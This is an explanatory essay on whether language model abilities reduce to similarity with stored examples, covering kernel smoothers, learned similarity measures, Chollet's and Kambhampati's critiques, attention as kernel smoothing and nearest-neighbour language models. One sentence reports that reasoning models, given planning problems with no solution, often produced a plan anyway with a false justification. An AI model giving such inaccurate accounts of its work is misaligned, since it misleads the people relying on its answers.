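# Learned similarity and deflationary accounts of language model competence

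## What does it mean to explain an ability by similarity to stored examples?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions improve. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can hold a conversation, translate and write working software, but people disagree about how they do these things. One old suggestion is that the model finds passages in its training text that resemble the input and returns what followed them, or a blend of what followed them. If so, a good answer would depend more on the size of the collection than on any ability of the program.

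In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat a version of this suggestion as a null hypothesis, the position to hold until the evidence rules it out. Their version is that models memorise and regurgitate patterns from their training data. They find that the best models do far better than many traditional critics of neural networks predicted, but they think that good performance alone cannot refute the hypothesis, and that researchers have to look at how the models learn and work internally.

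An explanation by resemblance depends on how resemblance is measured. In older statistical methods, a person usually chose the measure before giving the program any data. A language model is a neural network, and training a neural network produces the measure along with everything else the network learns. "It only goes by similarity" can therefore describe two very different machines, and we need some terms to distinguish them.

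### Deflationary accounts and competence

A deflationary account explains a performance in a way meant to show that the performer has less ability than it appears to have. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use "deflationism" more broadly, for the view that language models have no mental states at all. The dispute about similarity is narrower, because one can ask whether a program really knows how to multiply without first settling whether it has a mind.

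Their opening example shows how deflation works. A student does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests, and the tutor concludes that the student has learned arithmetic. Then the student scores at chance on other instructors' tests. Perhaps the tutor has been reusing questions and the student has memorised the answers. Every answer on the tutor's tests may have been correct, but the marks no longer support the tutor's conclusion.

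This student lacks competence, a reliable ability to do a kind of task, including new cases. Performance is what the student, or the program, does on a given occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, for whom competence consisted of internal capabilities such as knowledge of grammatical rules. Performance can also fall short of competence. Language models have had notorious trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues trace this to the form of the input, since the model receives chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than individual letters, which makes the problem more like bad eyesight than an inability to count.

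A deflationary account therefore has to explain how the right answers came about without the competence, as well as list the errors. In the student's case, the critic's explanation is memorisation. That is too crude to explain how a program gives sensible answers to inputs it has never seen, so the critic appeals to similarity to stored examples instead.

### Lookup, smoothing and kernels

Suppose a program stores examples, each consisting of an input x and the correct answer y. When a new input arrives, nearest-neighbour lookup finds the most similar stored input and returns its answer. A common variant averages the answers of the few closest examples. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in the online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) that a plain average ignores how close each example is, and that we would often like the closer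 ones to count for more.

For that we need a kernel: a function K that takes two inputs and returns a number saying how similar they are. For averaging, the number should never be negative, and it should be largest when the two inputs are identical. A kernel smoother then averages all the stored answers, weighting each by its example's similarity to the new input:

estimate(x) = [K(x₁, x)·y₁ + … + K(xₙ, x)·yₙ] / [K(x₁, x) + … + K(xₙ, x)]

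The final division makes the weights add up to one, so the estimate is a weighted average of the stored answers. It can therefore never exceed the largest stored answer or fall below the smallest, whatever the kernel. Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, and Watson (1964), in *Smooth Regression Analysis*, arrived at the estimate independently, and it is named after both.

### One set of data, opposite answers

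A small example shows how much depends on K. Suppose the program stores two points, A at (1, 3) with the answer +1 and B at (3, 1) with the answer −1. The new input, or query, is (0, 0). The kernel K is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points, so similarity is 1 at distance zero and drops quickly as distance grows.

Now decide which coordinate counts. If only the first one does, A is at distance 1 from the query and B at distance 3. Their weights are 0.607 and 0.011, and the estimate is (0.607 − 0.011) / (0.607 + 0.011), or +0.96. If only the second one counts, the distances swap and the estimate is −0.96. Mixtures give everything in between:

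| Share of first and second coordinate in d² | Weight of A | Weight of B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.607 | 0.011 | +0.96 |
| ¾ and ¼ | 0.223 | 0.030 | +0.76 |
| ½ and ½ | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.011 | 0.607 | −0.96 |

The stored examples and the averaging rule are the same in every row, so the similarity measure alone determines whether the program answers yes, no or neither.

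The same thing happens with words. A program might judge whether a film review is favourable by finding the more similar of two stored reviews, "the film was good" (favourable) and "the movie was bad" (unfavourable). Given the query "the film was not good", a program that compares shared words wrongly returns "favourable", because the query shares four words with the favourable review and only two, "the" and "was", with the unfavourable one. A program that compares meanings matches the query to "the movie was bad" and correctly returns "unfavourable". A critic who says that the program "just returned the label of the most similar review" describes both programs correctly but omits their only difference, which is how they measure similarity.

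Psychologists have used an adjustable measure of this kind for decades. In exemplar models of categorisation, a person sorts a new item by its similarity to remembered items. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, a recent paper in this tradition, gives each dimension of the items an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1, like the shares in the table. The weights can follow the person's current goals, as *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* explains, so the same memory can support different judgements on different occasions.

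How much the choice of similarity measure matters depends on the number of stored examples. Sriperumbudur (2008), in a conference talk, notes that reweighting the coordinates can reduce the errors of a nearest-neighbour rule on a finite sample but makes no difference in the limit of infinite data. A reviewer of *Generative Local Metric Learning for Kernel Regression* (2017) makes the same observation about the Nadaraya–Watson estimate. With unlimited data, some stored example is always extremely close to the query on every coordinate, and a search will find it using any measure that gives each coordinate some weight. A measure that ignores a relevant coordinate will still lead to errors, however much data there is. Real data are finite, and the paper itself reports that a well-chosen measure reduces the error considerably, especially when the inputs have many dimensions, as passages of text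 do.

### Feature maps and kernel machines

Choosing which coordinates count is a simple case of using a feature map, which is a function, usually written φ, that turns an input into a list of numbers. Each list is a point in a feature space, and one can measure similarity between these points instead of between the raw inputs. The feature map for the table's top row keeps the first coordinate and drops the other. A more complex one might turn a review into numbers for how favourable it is and how much it talks about the acting.

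The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) start from a feature map φ that turns a number x into the list (1, x, x², x³). A program that can only fit flat surfaces can then fit a cubic curve, because the curve is flat in the feature space, the space of these lists. The kernel of a feature map is the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′), which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

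This leads to another kind of predictor, the kernel machine, which returns a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples:

f(x) = β₁K(x₁, x) + … + βₙK(xₙ, x)

Training sets the coefficients β. Hanada shows in a few lines why a program that fits one number per feature ends up comparing inputs with stored examples. In the derivation, the fitted numbers all start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Every step adds multiples of the training examples' feature lists, so the fitted numbers are always a combination of those lists. Multiplying that combination by φ(x) gives exactly the sum above. The derivation requires a feature map that stays fixed during training.

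One can often compute the kernel without writing out the features. For inputs with 100 coordinates, the kernel (1 + x·x′)⁵ corresponds to about a hundred million features, but computing it takes only one inner product. The kernel in the two-point example corresponds to infinitely many features.

Unlike a kernel smoother, a kernel machine can have negative coefficients and weights that don't add up to one. Its answers can therefore fall outside the range of the stored answers.

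### Why lookup by a fixed similarity sounds deflationary

With a fixed kernel, someone chooses the similarity measure K before the program sees any data. K might count shared words or use the ordinary distance between raw inputs. Critics understandably find an explanation in these terms deflating. The whole rule fits in a sentence and is the same for chess, law and film reviews, so anything specific to the task must come from the stored examples. Far from those examples, the program has no basis for an answer.

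*Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the last point with a multiplication table. A table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 contains no answer to 13 × 12. Smoothing does not supply one either, because the correct answer is 156 and no average of the stored answers can exceed the largest, 144.

Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for an explanation that is meant to make an appeal to an ability unnecessary. It must compete with the explanation it would replace, so that we cannot accept both, and it must be better, for instance because it assumes less. The multiplication table meets both conditions. Someone who can multiply gets 13 × 12 right, but someone who only has the table does not, so the two explanations predict different results. If the program fails at 13 × 12, the table explains everything it did and assumes less.

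Some philosophers would consider an explanation by lookup deflating even if the lookup never failed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence because of how they process information. His example was a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, but takes its replies from an enormous table. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. For language models, I think the argument from errors on new cases would be stronger if critics didn't often combine it with the objection to the mechanism. A critic may begin with such errors and, when a better model stops making them, fall back on that objection.

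### When the measure itself comes from the data

K does not have to be chosen in advance. In *Metric Learning for Kernel Regression*, Weinberger and Tesauro (2007) fit the distance function to the examples. Their method hides one stored answer, estimates it from the remaining examples, records the squared error, and repeats this for every example. It then adjusts the distance function to reduce the total error.

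Two points are too few to show this, so we add a point C at (1, 1) with the answer +1. If only the first coordinate counts, C coincides with A, the estimate for C is +0.76, and the total squared error over the three points is 4.11. If only the second counts, C coincides with B, the estimate for C is −0.76, and the total is 8.10. B contributes 4 to both totals because it is the only negative example, so no measure can recover its answer when that answer is hidden. Of these two measures, the method picks the one that uses the first coordinate because its total error is lower, without anyone specifying in advance that the first coordinate matters.

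The early methods that Sriperumbudur lists could stretch, rotate or drop coordinates and do nothing else. A neural network has far more freedom. People specify its layout, and training sets the numbers that turn the raw input, layer by layer, into the features from which the last layer computes its answer. Hanada accordingly describes deep learning as a method that learns its kernel too. (Kernels with learned parameters also turn up inside language models, in the component called attention.)

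The multiplication table illustrates how this affects the deflationary account. Suppose a kernel machine has a feature map that turns a pair of numbers into their product. It then needs only one stored example, such as 2 × 3 = 6. The similarity between that example and the query 13 × 12 is 6 times 156, the coefficient that fits the stored example is 1/6, and the machine returns 156. It will get every other multiplication right too. It still answers by a weighted sum of similarities to stored examples, in the full technical sense, but the multiplying happens in the feature map. If a programmer wrote that map, the programmer supplied the ability, whereas if training produced it, the program acquired the ability.

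The claim that a language model answers by similarity to stored examples can mean two things. The fixed-kernel claim is that the model uses a similarity measure fixed before training, such as word overlap. The learned-similarity claim is that it uses similarity in a feature space that training produced. The fixed-kernel claim predicts failures and competes with the claim that the model is competent. It is much less clear that the learned-similarity claim does either. If training can make almost any two inputs similar, it is unclear whether appealing to similarity explains an ability away or only tells us to look for it in the learned feature space.

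## Who says that language models work by similarity, and which claim do they make?

The critics François Chollet and Subbarao Kambhampati both explain language models mainly in terms of lookup. Chollet created Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, works on automated planning, where a program has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Both have explained their views at length, but their texts do not always make the same claim.

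### A database that contains programs

Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) starts from word2vec, a program that Google researchers built in 2013. Word2vec gave every word a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training moved the embeddings of words that often occur together close to each other. The researchers then noticed that they could do arithmetic with embeddings. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave an embedding near that of "queen", although nobody had trained the program to do this.

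Chollet thinks that language models extend the same principle. Their main component, attention, computes a new embedding for each word by blending the embeddings of the words in the text, giving more weight to those that are already close to it. The model repeats this in each layer, making each embedding space from the one before. A small step in such a space changes the meaning only slightly, and a point halfway between two others has a meaning in between. Chollet therefore calls a language model a "continuous, interpolative" database, where interpolating means filling in values between known points. Users can retrieve things from such a database that its makers did not put in, though some of them will be false or meaningless.

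So far, this account is smoothing with a learned measure of similarity, but Chollet adds that the database holds programs as well as facts. Word2vec could turn a singular noun into a plural by adding one list of numbers to the list that represents the noun. A language model can rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, and Chollet writes that it can store "arbitrarily complex vector functions", which map points in the embedding space to other points. The instruction to rewrite something in a certain style is the key that selects the program, and the program's inputs are the poem and Shakespeare's name.

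That is much less deflationary than the word "database" suggests. A computer told to sort a file also looks up its sorting program by name, but it can still sort. How well it sorts depends on the stored program. Chollet nevertheless concludes that a model does not understand a request but merely fetches the program that the prompt points to. His evidence is that swapping "rewrite" for "rephrase" can change the result, although the request is the same. He also calls the analogy "only a mental model" and recommends using several.

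### From curve fitting to local generalisation

In chapter 19 of the third edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), Chollet uses this idea to argue that neural networks are limited. He describes a network as a curve with a great many adjustable numbers, and training as fitting that curve to examples. He argues that such a curve can only store information, so it is a kind of database. The numbers stop changing when training ends, so the database is static and can only be used for retrieval. He concludes that networks can handle inputs that differ a little from their training examples but fail on anything really new. He calls this local generalisation and contrasts it with the extreme generalisation of people, who can adapt to new situations with little or no data.

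Chollet's examples come from older models. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because a trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the web. Models that could solve a familiar riddle about Alice's brothers and sisters often got it wrong when the numbers were changed. Language models added large numbers with about 70% accuracy and did better on common digits. Chollet took this as a sign that they were interpolating between remembered sums instead of carrying digits.

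Chollet explains what he means by interpolation in an earlier chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*. He trains a network on images of handwritten digits with shuffled labels, and it learns the meaningless labels anyway. He then explains why a network that can memorise anything ever generalises. Natural data such as digits, faces and sentences fill only a small, smooth region, called a manifold, in the space of possible inputs. Training approximates this manifold, and the network interpolates along it. Chollet distinguishes this from averaging raw inputs. The pixel-by-pixel average of two digits is usually not a digit, but a path along the manifold connects them through images that all look like digits.

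So Chollet clearly has a learned similarity in mind. But a few lines later he writes that interpolation only helps with things "very close to what you've seen before".

Later in chapter 19, Chollet makes a different argument that I find more interesting. He distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. In value-centric abstraction, we relate things by distance. Someone who sees many beetles groups the similar ones, forms a typical example of each group, and compares the next beetle with those examples. In program-centric abstraction, we look for an exact match of structure, as when a programmer notices that two functions perform the same steps on different data and replaces them with one. People combine the two all the time. According to Chollet, networks are very good at the first kind and have "basically no ability" to produce the second. A network needs a huge number of examples to learn to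 sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining for lists of ten. A few lines of ordinary code can sort lists of any length.

However, he adds that the two kinds lie on a spectrum, because one can embed a discrete program in a continuous space to some extent.

Chollet makes this version of the argument without objecting to similarity itself. He believes that nothing we meet is completely unprecedented and that people make sense of new things by analogy with old ones. In an interview for Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* (2026), the journalist suggested that he too would approach an unfamiliar game by thinking of similar situations. Chollet replied that models have many abstractions and more knowledge than the journalist, but are poor at recombining them on the spot.

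### Approximate retrieval

In a 2023 column for *Communications of the ACM*, Kambhampati calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". The column describes his group's experiments with Blocks World, a standard planning exercise about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems. To find out whether it was planning or retrieving, the group replaced the names of the objects and actions with misleading ones. The logic of the problems stayed the same, and ordinary planning programs had no trouble with them, but GPT-4's performance collapsed.

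The experiment shows that GPT-4 depended on familiar names. We would expect this from a fixed measure such as word overlap, but a learned measure tied to the names would also fail when the names were changed. Kambhampati does not specify the measure. He also writes that if further training on planning problems improved a model, it would only convert planning into retrieval from memory. It is then hard to say what could count against retrieval, since failure after renaming is evidence for it and success after more training is compatible with it.

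Two years later, *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reported better results for reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary Blocks World problems and 52.8% of 600 renamed ones. LLaMA 3.1 405B, the older model that did best on the ordinary problems, solved 62.6% of them and 0.8% of the renamed ones. The reasoning models still made mistakes on larger problems, and when a problem had no solution, they often produced a plan anyway, with a false justification.

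Kambhampati and his co-authors describe the training of reasoning models as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". The model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic checker picks out those with the right answer, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Over many rounds, the model incorporates the checker's verdicts and needs fewer attempts to get an answer right. They leave open whether this training takes the models beyond approximate retrieval.

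The word "compiling" supports the deflationary side less than it may seem to. A compiled program does the same job as the original in another form, so if training compiled a reasoning procedure completely, the model could solve everything the procedure solves. On this account, the model falls short because the compiling is only partial, so it does well on problems up to a certain length and worse on longer ones. That is a claim about where the model fails, and it could be true whether or not we call the method retrieval.

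In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati places approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though nearer to pattern matching. He compares the intermediate text a model writes to words that people mumble to jog their memory, which need not make sense as long as they make the right continuation more likely. The article describes this retrieval as taking place among embeddings, so the similarity is now learned and also depends on what the model has just written. Kambhampati thinks that models mostly do not learn the algorithm for a task, but he treats all this as a working hypothesis. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, and he readily agreed that such systems achieve remarkable things.

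### Three measures and what they predict

In these texts, "similarity" can refer to the fixed-kernel claim or to either of two versions of the learned-similarity claim. In the frozen version, training produces one similarity measure, which the model uses for every input. In the recomputed version, the model computes a new measure for each context, for instance from examples in the prompt.

We can see the difference with the two stored points from the previous section, A at (1, 3) with the answer +1 and B at (3, 1) with the answer −1. The prompt supplies a third example, C at (1, 1), and asks about the point (3, 3). If C's answer is +1, the first coordinate determines the answer. Points with a 1 there are positive and points with a 3 are negative, so the right answer for (3, 3) is −1. If C's answer is −1, the second coordinate determines the answer, which is +1 for (3, 3). All three programs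 average over A, B and C with the same kernel as before.

| Similarity measure | C is +1 (right answer −1) | C is −1 (right answer +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: both coordinates count equally | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Frozen: training picked the first coordinate | −0.57 | −0.79 |
| Recomputed: picks a coordinate for each prompt | −0.57 | +0.57 |

The fixed measure gets the sign wrong on both tasks. The frozen measure gets it right on the kind of task it was fitted to and wrong on the other, even though the prompt contains the example needed to correct it. The recomputing program uses the hidden-answer test from the previous section to pick its coordinate and gets the sign right on both tasks.

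The fixed-kernel claim predicts that a language model does worse as a problem's wording gets less like its training text. Renaming the objects in a problem should lower the model's accuracy, and if one number in a well-known question is changed, the model should still give the original answer. We can make these predictions before running the model, because we can count the words a problem shares with the training text.

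A frozen learned measure may still work after both changes if training has produced features that don't depend on names or register numbers. It fails when a new task depends on a distinction that the features leave out, and examples in the prompt can't fix that. We would have to know the features to predict where this happens. The features can be imperfect on familiar tasks too. When Chollet doubled the size of his digit images by adding random noise, the network's accuracy was about one percentage point lower than when he added blanks, so the network had not fully learned to disregard the noise.

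The recomputed version predicts least about novelty. The model can handle an input unlike anything in its training data, as long as the context indicates what matters and the model can detect it. The model is expected to fail when the context is uninformative or when training has not prepared it to interpret that context.

### How the argument slides from one claim to the other

Suppose a critic is discussing a model that judges film reviews. The model was trained only on the two reviews from the previous section, "the film was good" and "the movie was bad".

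1. The critic says that the model only returns the answer to the most similar review it has seen.
2. Someone objects that the model correctly classifies "I would rather have watched paint dry", which shares no word with either review.
3. The critic replies that the similarity is not word overlap, of course. The model has learned a space in which the new review lies near "the movie was bad".
4. The critic concludes that the model must fail on anything far from its training data.

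The reply in step 3 is hard to deny. Networks compute their answers from learned features, and a theorem by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos seems to show that every network trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine. But step 4 sounds like a limit only because "far" again means far in wording. The paint review was as far away in wording as a review can be, but it was close by the learned measure, and the model got it right. Whether another input is far by the learned measure depends on where the network puts it, which the critic has not checked. If the critic calls an input far only after the model fails on it, the critic can never be wrong but also predicts nothing.

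A critic can avoid this by using the learned measure of similarity throughout and giving evidence about what it leaves out. The model's limits then follow from that evidence, and the fact that the model uses similarity adds little to the argument.

### Does Chollet make this move?

Some of his sentences fit the pattern. He explains generalisation by interpolation on a learned manifold, then limits it to things very close to the training data without saying how to measure closeness. Two sentences with no words in common may be close on the manifold.

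The question about steel and feathers is an odd illustration of the limit. Chollet presents it as a case in which a tiny variation on a familiar pattern defeats the model. The model failed because it treated the new question as the same as the old one, which had almost identical wording. Word overlap explains this mistake well, and a learned measure that registered the weights in the question would not have produced it. The example therefore shows that ChatGPT used a shallow measure on that question, but it is little evidence of what a better measure could handle.

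Chollet warns his readers not to confuse raw and learned similarity, so it would be unfair to accuse him of that confusion. He needs a premise that connects interpolation in a learned space with merely local generalisation, and his distinction between two kinds of abstraction supplies one. If training can only produce spaces suited to value-centric comparison, networks will fail on tasks that call for matching structure, however abstract their features are. This argument does not equivocate between raw and learned similarity, but it rests entirely on the premise about what training can produce, and calling the network a curve or a database adds nothing to it.

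The premise is not obvious either. In the technical sense, matching structure is itself a use of similarity, because we can define a kernel that returns 1 if two inputs have the same structure and 0 otherwise. So the disagreement is about whether training can produce features that record structure. Chapter 15 of Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* repeats that these models can store arbitrarily complex vector functions, while chapter 19 denies that most programs we might want can take the form of a continuous mapping. These statements are compatible, because a function can be very complex and still be a bad way to sort a list, but the first makes it harder to tell where the limit is.

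The best reply on Chollet's behalf is that the similarity measure, though learned and however abstract, is fixed once training ends. A new task may require a comparison that nothing in the training data required, and a network whose weights no longer change cannot learn to make it. The frozen program in the table fails for this reason. The reply does not depend on surface similarity, and it is consistent with what Chollet told his interviewer about recombining knowledge on the spot.

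The argument's weak point is the step from static numbers to a static measure. The recomputing program in the table also has a fixed fitting procedure, but it arrives at different measures because the procedure takes the prompt's examples as input. Attention also computes embeddings from the text at hand, so the same word can have different embeddings in different texts. In a trained network, then, the rule for getting from a context to a measure is fixed, but the measure can change with the context. A Python interpreter is fixed in the same way, and it runs code that its makers never saw.

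Chollet can fall back on the weaker claim that the rule lets a network select among comparisons it has learned but not build new ones. This is a substantive claim about networks, and the static numbers alone do not establish it. He makes an exception for systems that do extra work while answering. In chapter 19 he credits OpenAI's o3 with signs of genuine fluid intelligence on his ARC puzzles. He describes two kinds of extra work there, further training and searching through possible reasoning steps, and only further training changes the network's numbers.

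Results from 2026 make the reply weaker still. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports tripling the score of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing its weights, by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng, Wang and colleagues also left the models' weights unchanged in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had the models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened, and plan with it. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%. Chollet could answer that the surrounding software did the recombining. That is plausible for Zeng and colleagues' elaborate procedure, but less so for OpenAI's two settings, which mostly gave the model access to its own earlier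 reasoning and summaries.

### The same mistake in reverse

Defenders of language models can make the opposite error. One might argue that o1-preview does not work by similarity because it solved more than half of the renamed Blocks World problems. The result counts against a similarity measure based on names, and so against the fixed-kernel claim, but not against the learned-similarity claim. A network whose features record what each action does to the blocks, whatever the action is called, would represent a renamed problem as very similar to an ordinary one and could solve it by similarity.

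Newer successes invite the same inference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how that model wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand and used them to plan. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, feels vindicated because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. The notes are good evidence that the system as a whole can do the program-centric work that Chollet thought networks could not do, but they are not evidence about how the network produces each line. It might well do that by comparison in a learned feature space. Marcus himself regrets how little we know about how the system works.

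Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, whom Quanta Magazine quotes in defence of reasoning models, avoids the error by not discussing similarity. He finds it more productive to talk about what the models can do than about why they can do it. That is a reasonable attitude for someone who wants to use them, but it does not refute the learned-similarity claim. A defender would need a result that no learned measure could produce, and it is not obvious what such a result would look like.

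## Over what does a transformer smooth, its prompt or its training data?

Chollet describes attention as turning each word's embedding into a blend of the embeddings around it. This description has an exact mathematical counterpart, since attention is a Nadaraya–Watson kernel smoother. A critic can therefore cite a formula as evidence that the central component of a language model takes weighted averages. But those averages are over the text in the prompt, while the critic's claim was about the training data.

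### An attention head is a kernel smoother

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that alternate attention layers with other kinds of layer. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head, one unit of an attention layer, then computes a new vector for each token. We write x for the token's current vector and x₁ to xₙ for the vectors of all tokens up to and including it.

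1. The head multiplies x by a learned matrix W₁ to get a query. It multiplies each xᵢ by a second learned matrix W₂ to get a key, and by a third to get a value, vᵢ.
2. It takes the inner product of the query with each key and applies the exponential function, which makes every result positive.
3. It divides the results by their sum and uses them as weights to average the values.

The query and the keys affect the result only through the inner product (W₁x)·(W₂xᵢ). We can write this as x·Wxᵢ, where W is a single matrix that combines the other two. If we now define K(x, xᵢ) as exp(x·Wxᵢ), the head returns

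output(x) = [K(x, x₁)·v₁ + … + K(x, xₙ)·vₙ] / [K(x, x₁) + … + K(x, xₙ)]

This is the kernel smoother's formula again, with the query as the new input, the keys as the stored inputs and the values as the stored answers. (Real models also divide the inner product by a constant, which W can absorb.) *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) described attention this way. Shalizi reached the same conclusion independently in 2023 and credits that paper with what seems to be the first published statement of it.

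Unlike textbook kernels, this one is not symmetric. A head can give "dog" a large weight when computing the new vector for "it", but give "it" a small weight when computing the new vector for "dog". The asymmetry seems to matter little in practice. When Tsai and colleagues forced the kernel to be symmetric, their models translated and predicted text about as well as before. When they replaced the exponential with the plain inner product, training failed, which they attribute to the negative weights that the inner product allows.

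The formula specifies how a head combines the values but hardly restricts what it treats as similar. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that this type of attention can learn any asymmetric indefinite kernel, a class that drops the usual requirements on a similarity measure. Training sets both the token vectors and W. Shalizi points out that one can stretch or rotate all the vectors and change W to compensate, without changing any prediction. The distance between two embeddings is therefore a poor guide to the similarity a head assigns them.

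### What the identity leaves out

The identity holds for one head, but a transformer has many stacked layers, each with many heads, and each head has its own kernel.

A network with fixed weights can still measure similarity differently in each context because its layers are stacked. The word "bank" enters the first layer with the same vector in "the river bank" and "the savings bank". That layer adds information from "river" or "savings" to the vector, so a head in the second layer can treat the two uses of "bank" as similar to different words.

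Two smoothers in a row are not always equivalent to one. With token A at −1 on a line, token B at +1 and the query at 0, the kernel exp(−d²/2) from the two-point example gives A and B equal weights. In a single smoother, adding a token C at 1.5 reduces both weights but keeps them equal, because the kernel compares the query with one token at a time. But if a first head moves the query to the smoothed average of all four positions, including its own, adding C shifts the query from 0 to 0.19. A second head that compares this new position with A and B then gives B about 1.47 times the weight of A. No kernel on the original inputs can do this, because adding C doesn't change the original positions of A, B or the query.

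The feed-forward layers between the attention layers process each token's vector separately, without averaging over anything, and can produce results that no average could. Suppose two attention heads have copied the numbers 13 and 12 from the prompt into one vector. A feed-forward layer can approximate squaring, so it can compute (13 + 12)² = 625 and (13 − 12)² = 1, subtract, and divide by 4 to get 156, the product of 13 and 12. Whether a given model multiplies this way is an empirical question, but the smoothing in its attention heads does not prevent it.

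Tsai and colleagues state that they reformulate only the attention, leaving out the feed-forward layers and the steps that rescale each vector and add a layer's input back to its output.

### One phrase, two databases

Shalizi gives two sketches of how a language model works. The first, "Take I", is very close to what critics have in mind. The program looks at the recent text, finds similar-looking contexts in the training data, and draws the next word from the distribution of words that followed them. Then it adds the word to the text and starts again.

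He then lists the problems with this sketch. Models work with tokens instead of words, though this is a minor point. The sketch does not say what makes contexts "similar", and the fixed-kernel and learned-similarity claims differ on this point. And the model does not keep its training data for comparison. Shalizi says these models have between a billion and a hundred billion parameters, far too few to store their training text. His second sketch therefore drops the search through the training data. In it, the model smooths over the tokens in the current context and passes the result through a feed-forward network.

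"The model averages over similar contexts" can refer to contexts in the prompt or in the training data, which makes it easy to prove one claim and conclude the other. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the attention heads average over the tokens of the question, and "Paris" is not one of them. The information that leads to "Paris" must come from the model's weights, which gradient descent shaped using the training text. The smoothing formula explains how the model combines "capital" and "France", but not how it gets from them to "Paris". If the prompt contains worked examples, a head can average over stored questions and answers in the ordinary sense, but the user has supplied them.

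The formula for attention can also describe a method that does sum over its training data. *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) rewrites ordinary linear regression as a restricted form of attention, in which the keys are the training observations and the values are their known outcomes. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to two observations, x = 1 with outcome 2 and x = 2 with outcome 4. For a new input x, the weight of each observation is x times its own input, divided by 5, the sum of the squared inputs. At x = 10, the weights are 2 and 4, and the prediction is 2·2 + 4·4 = 20. This method is a kernel machine, not a smoother. It sums training outcomes, weighted by a similarity measure that comes from the data, and it gives the right answer far outside the range of those outcomes. Hardly anyone would say that a regression line merely retrieves,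 so describing a model by a similarity formula over training data does not by itself deflate its competence either.

Shalizi is annoyed by the word "attention", which he thinks has nothing to do with the psychological kind, but he thinks the identity between attention and kernel smoothing takes nothing away from the engineering achievement. He contrasts two reactions to it, "It's just kernel smoothing" and "You can do that with just kernel smoothing!?!" Large and able groups worked on kernel methods for years without getting anything like these results. Since a key step is decades old, he wonders what else people have missed about familiar tools. We can therefore infer little about the competence of the best methods in a family from knowing which family they belong to.

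### Literal lookup over the training data

One line of research implemented Shalizi's first sketch as an addition to an ordinary model. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. They ran a trained transformer once more over its training text, 103 million tokens from Wikipedia. At each position they stored the vector the model had computed for the preceding context, together with the token that came next.

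To predict a new token, the system computes the vector for the current context and finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to it. Each neighbour adds a weight of exp(−d²) to the token that followed it, where d is its distance from the current vector. The system then mixes the result with the model's own prediction, giving the neighbours about a quarter of the weight. The neighbours' part is a kernel smoother over training examples in a learned feature space.

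| Method | What it compares the input with | What it combines | Where the measure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Tokens in the prompt | Vectors computed from those tokens | Learned matrices, applied to vectors that depend on the prompt |
| Linear regression | Training observations | Their outcomes | The same observations |
| kNN-LM's neighbours | Contexts in the stored text | The token after each context | The trained model's features |

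The usual measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 18 means that a model predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Using the neighbours lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, a record at the time, without further training.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested two alternatives to the learned measure of similarity. They first replaced the neighbours with a model that matches the last few words exactly, which is a fixed measure of similarity. This improved perplexity by only 0.2, compared with 1.9 for the learned features on the same validation text. They then trained a transformer until it had memorised the whole training set, and mixing in its predictions improved perplexity by only 0.1. So neither word overlap nor memorised answers could replace the learned measure.

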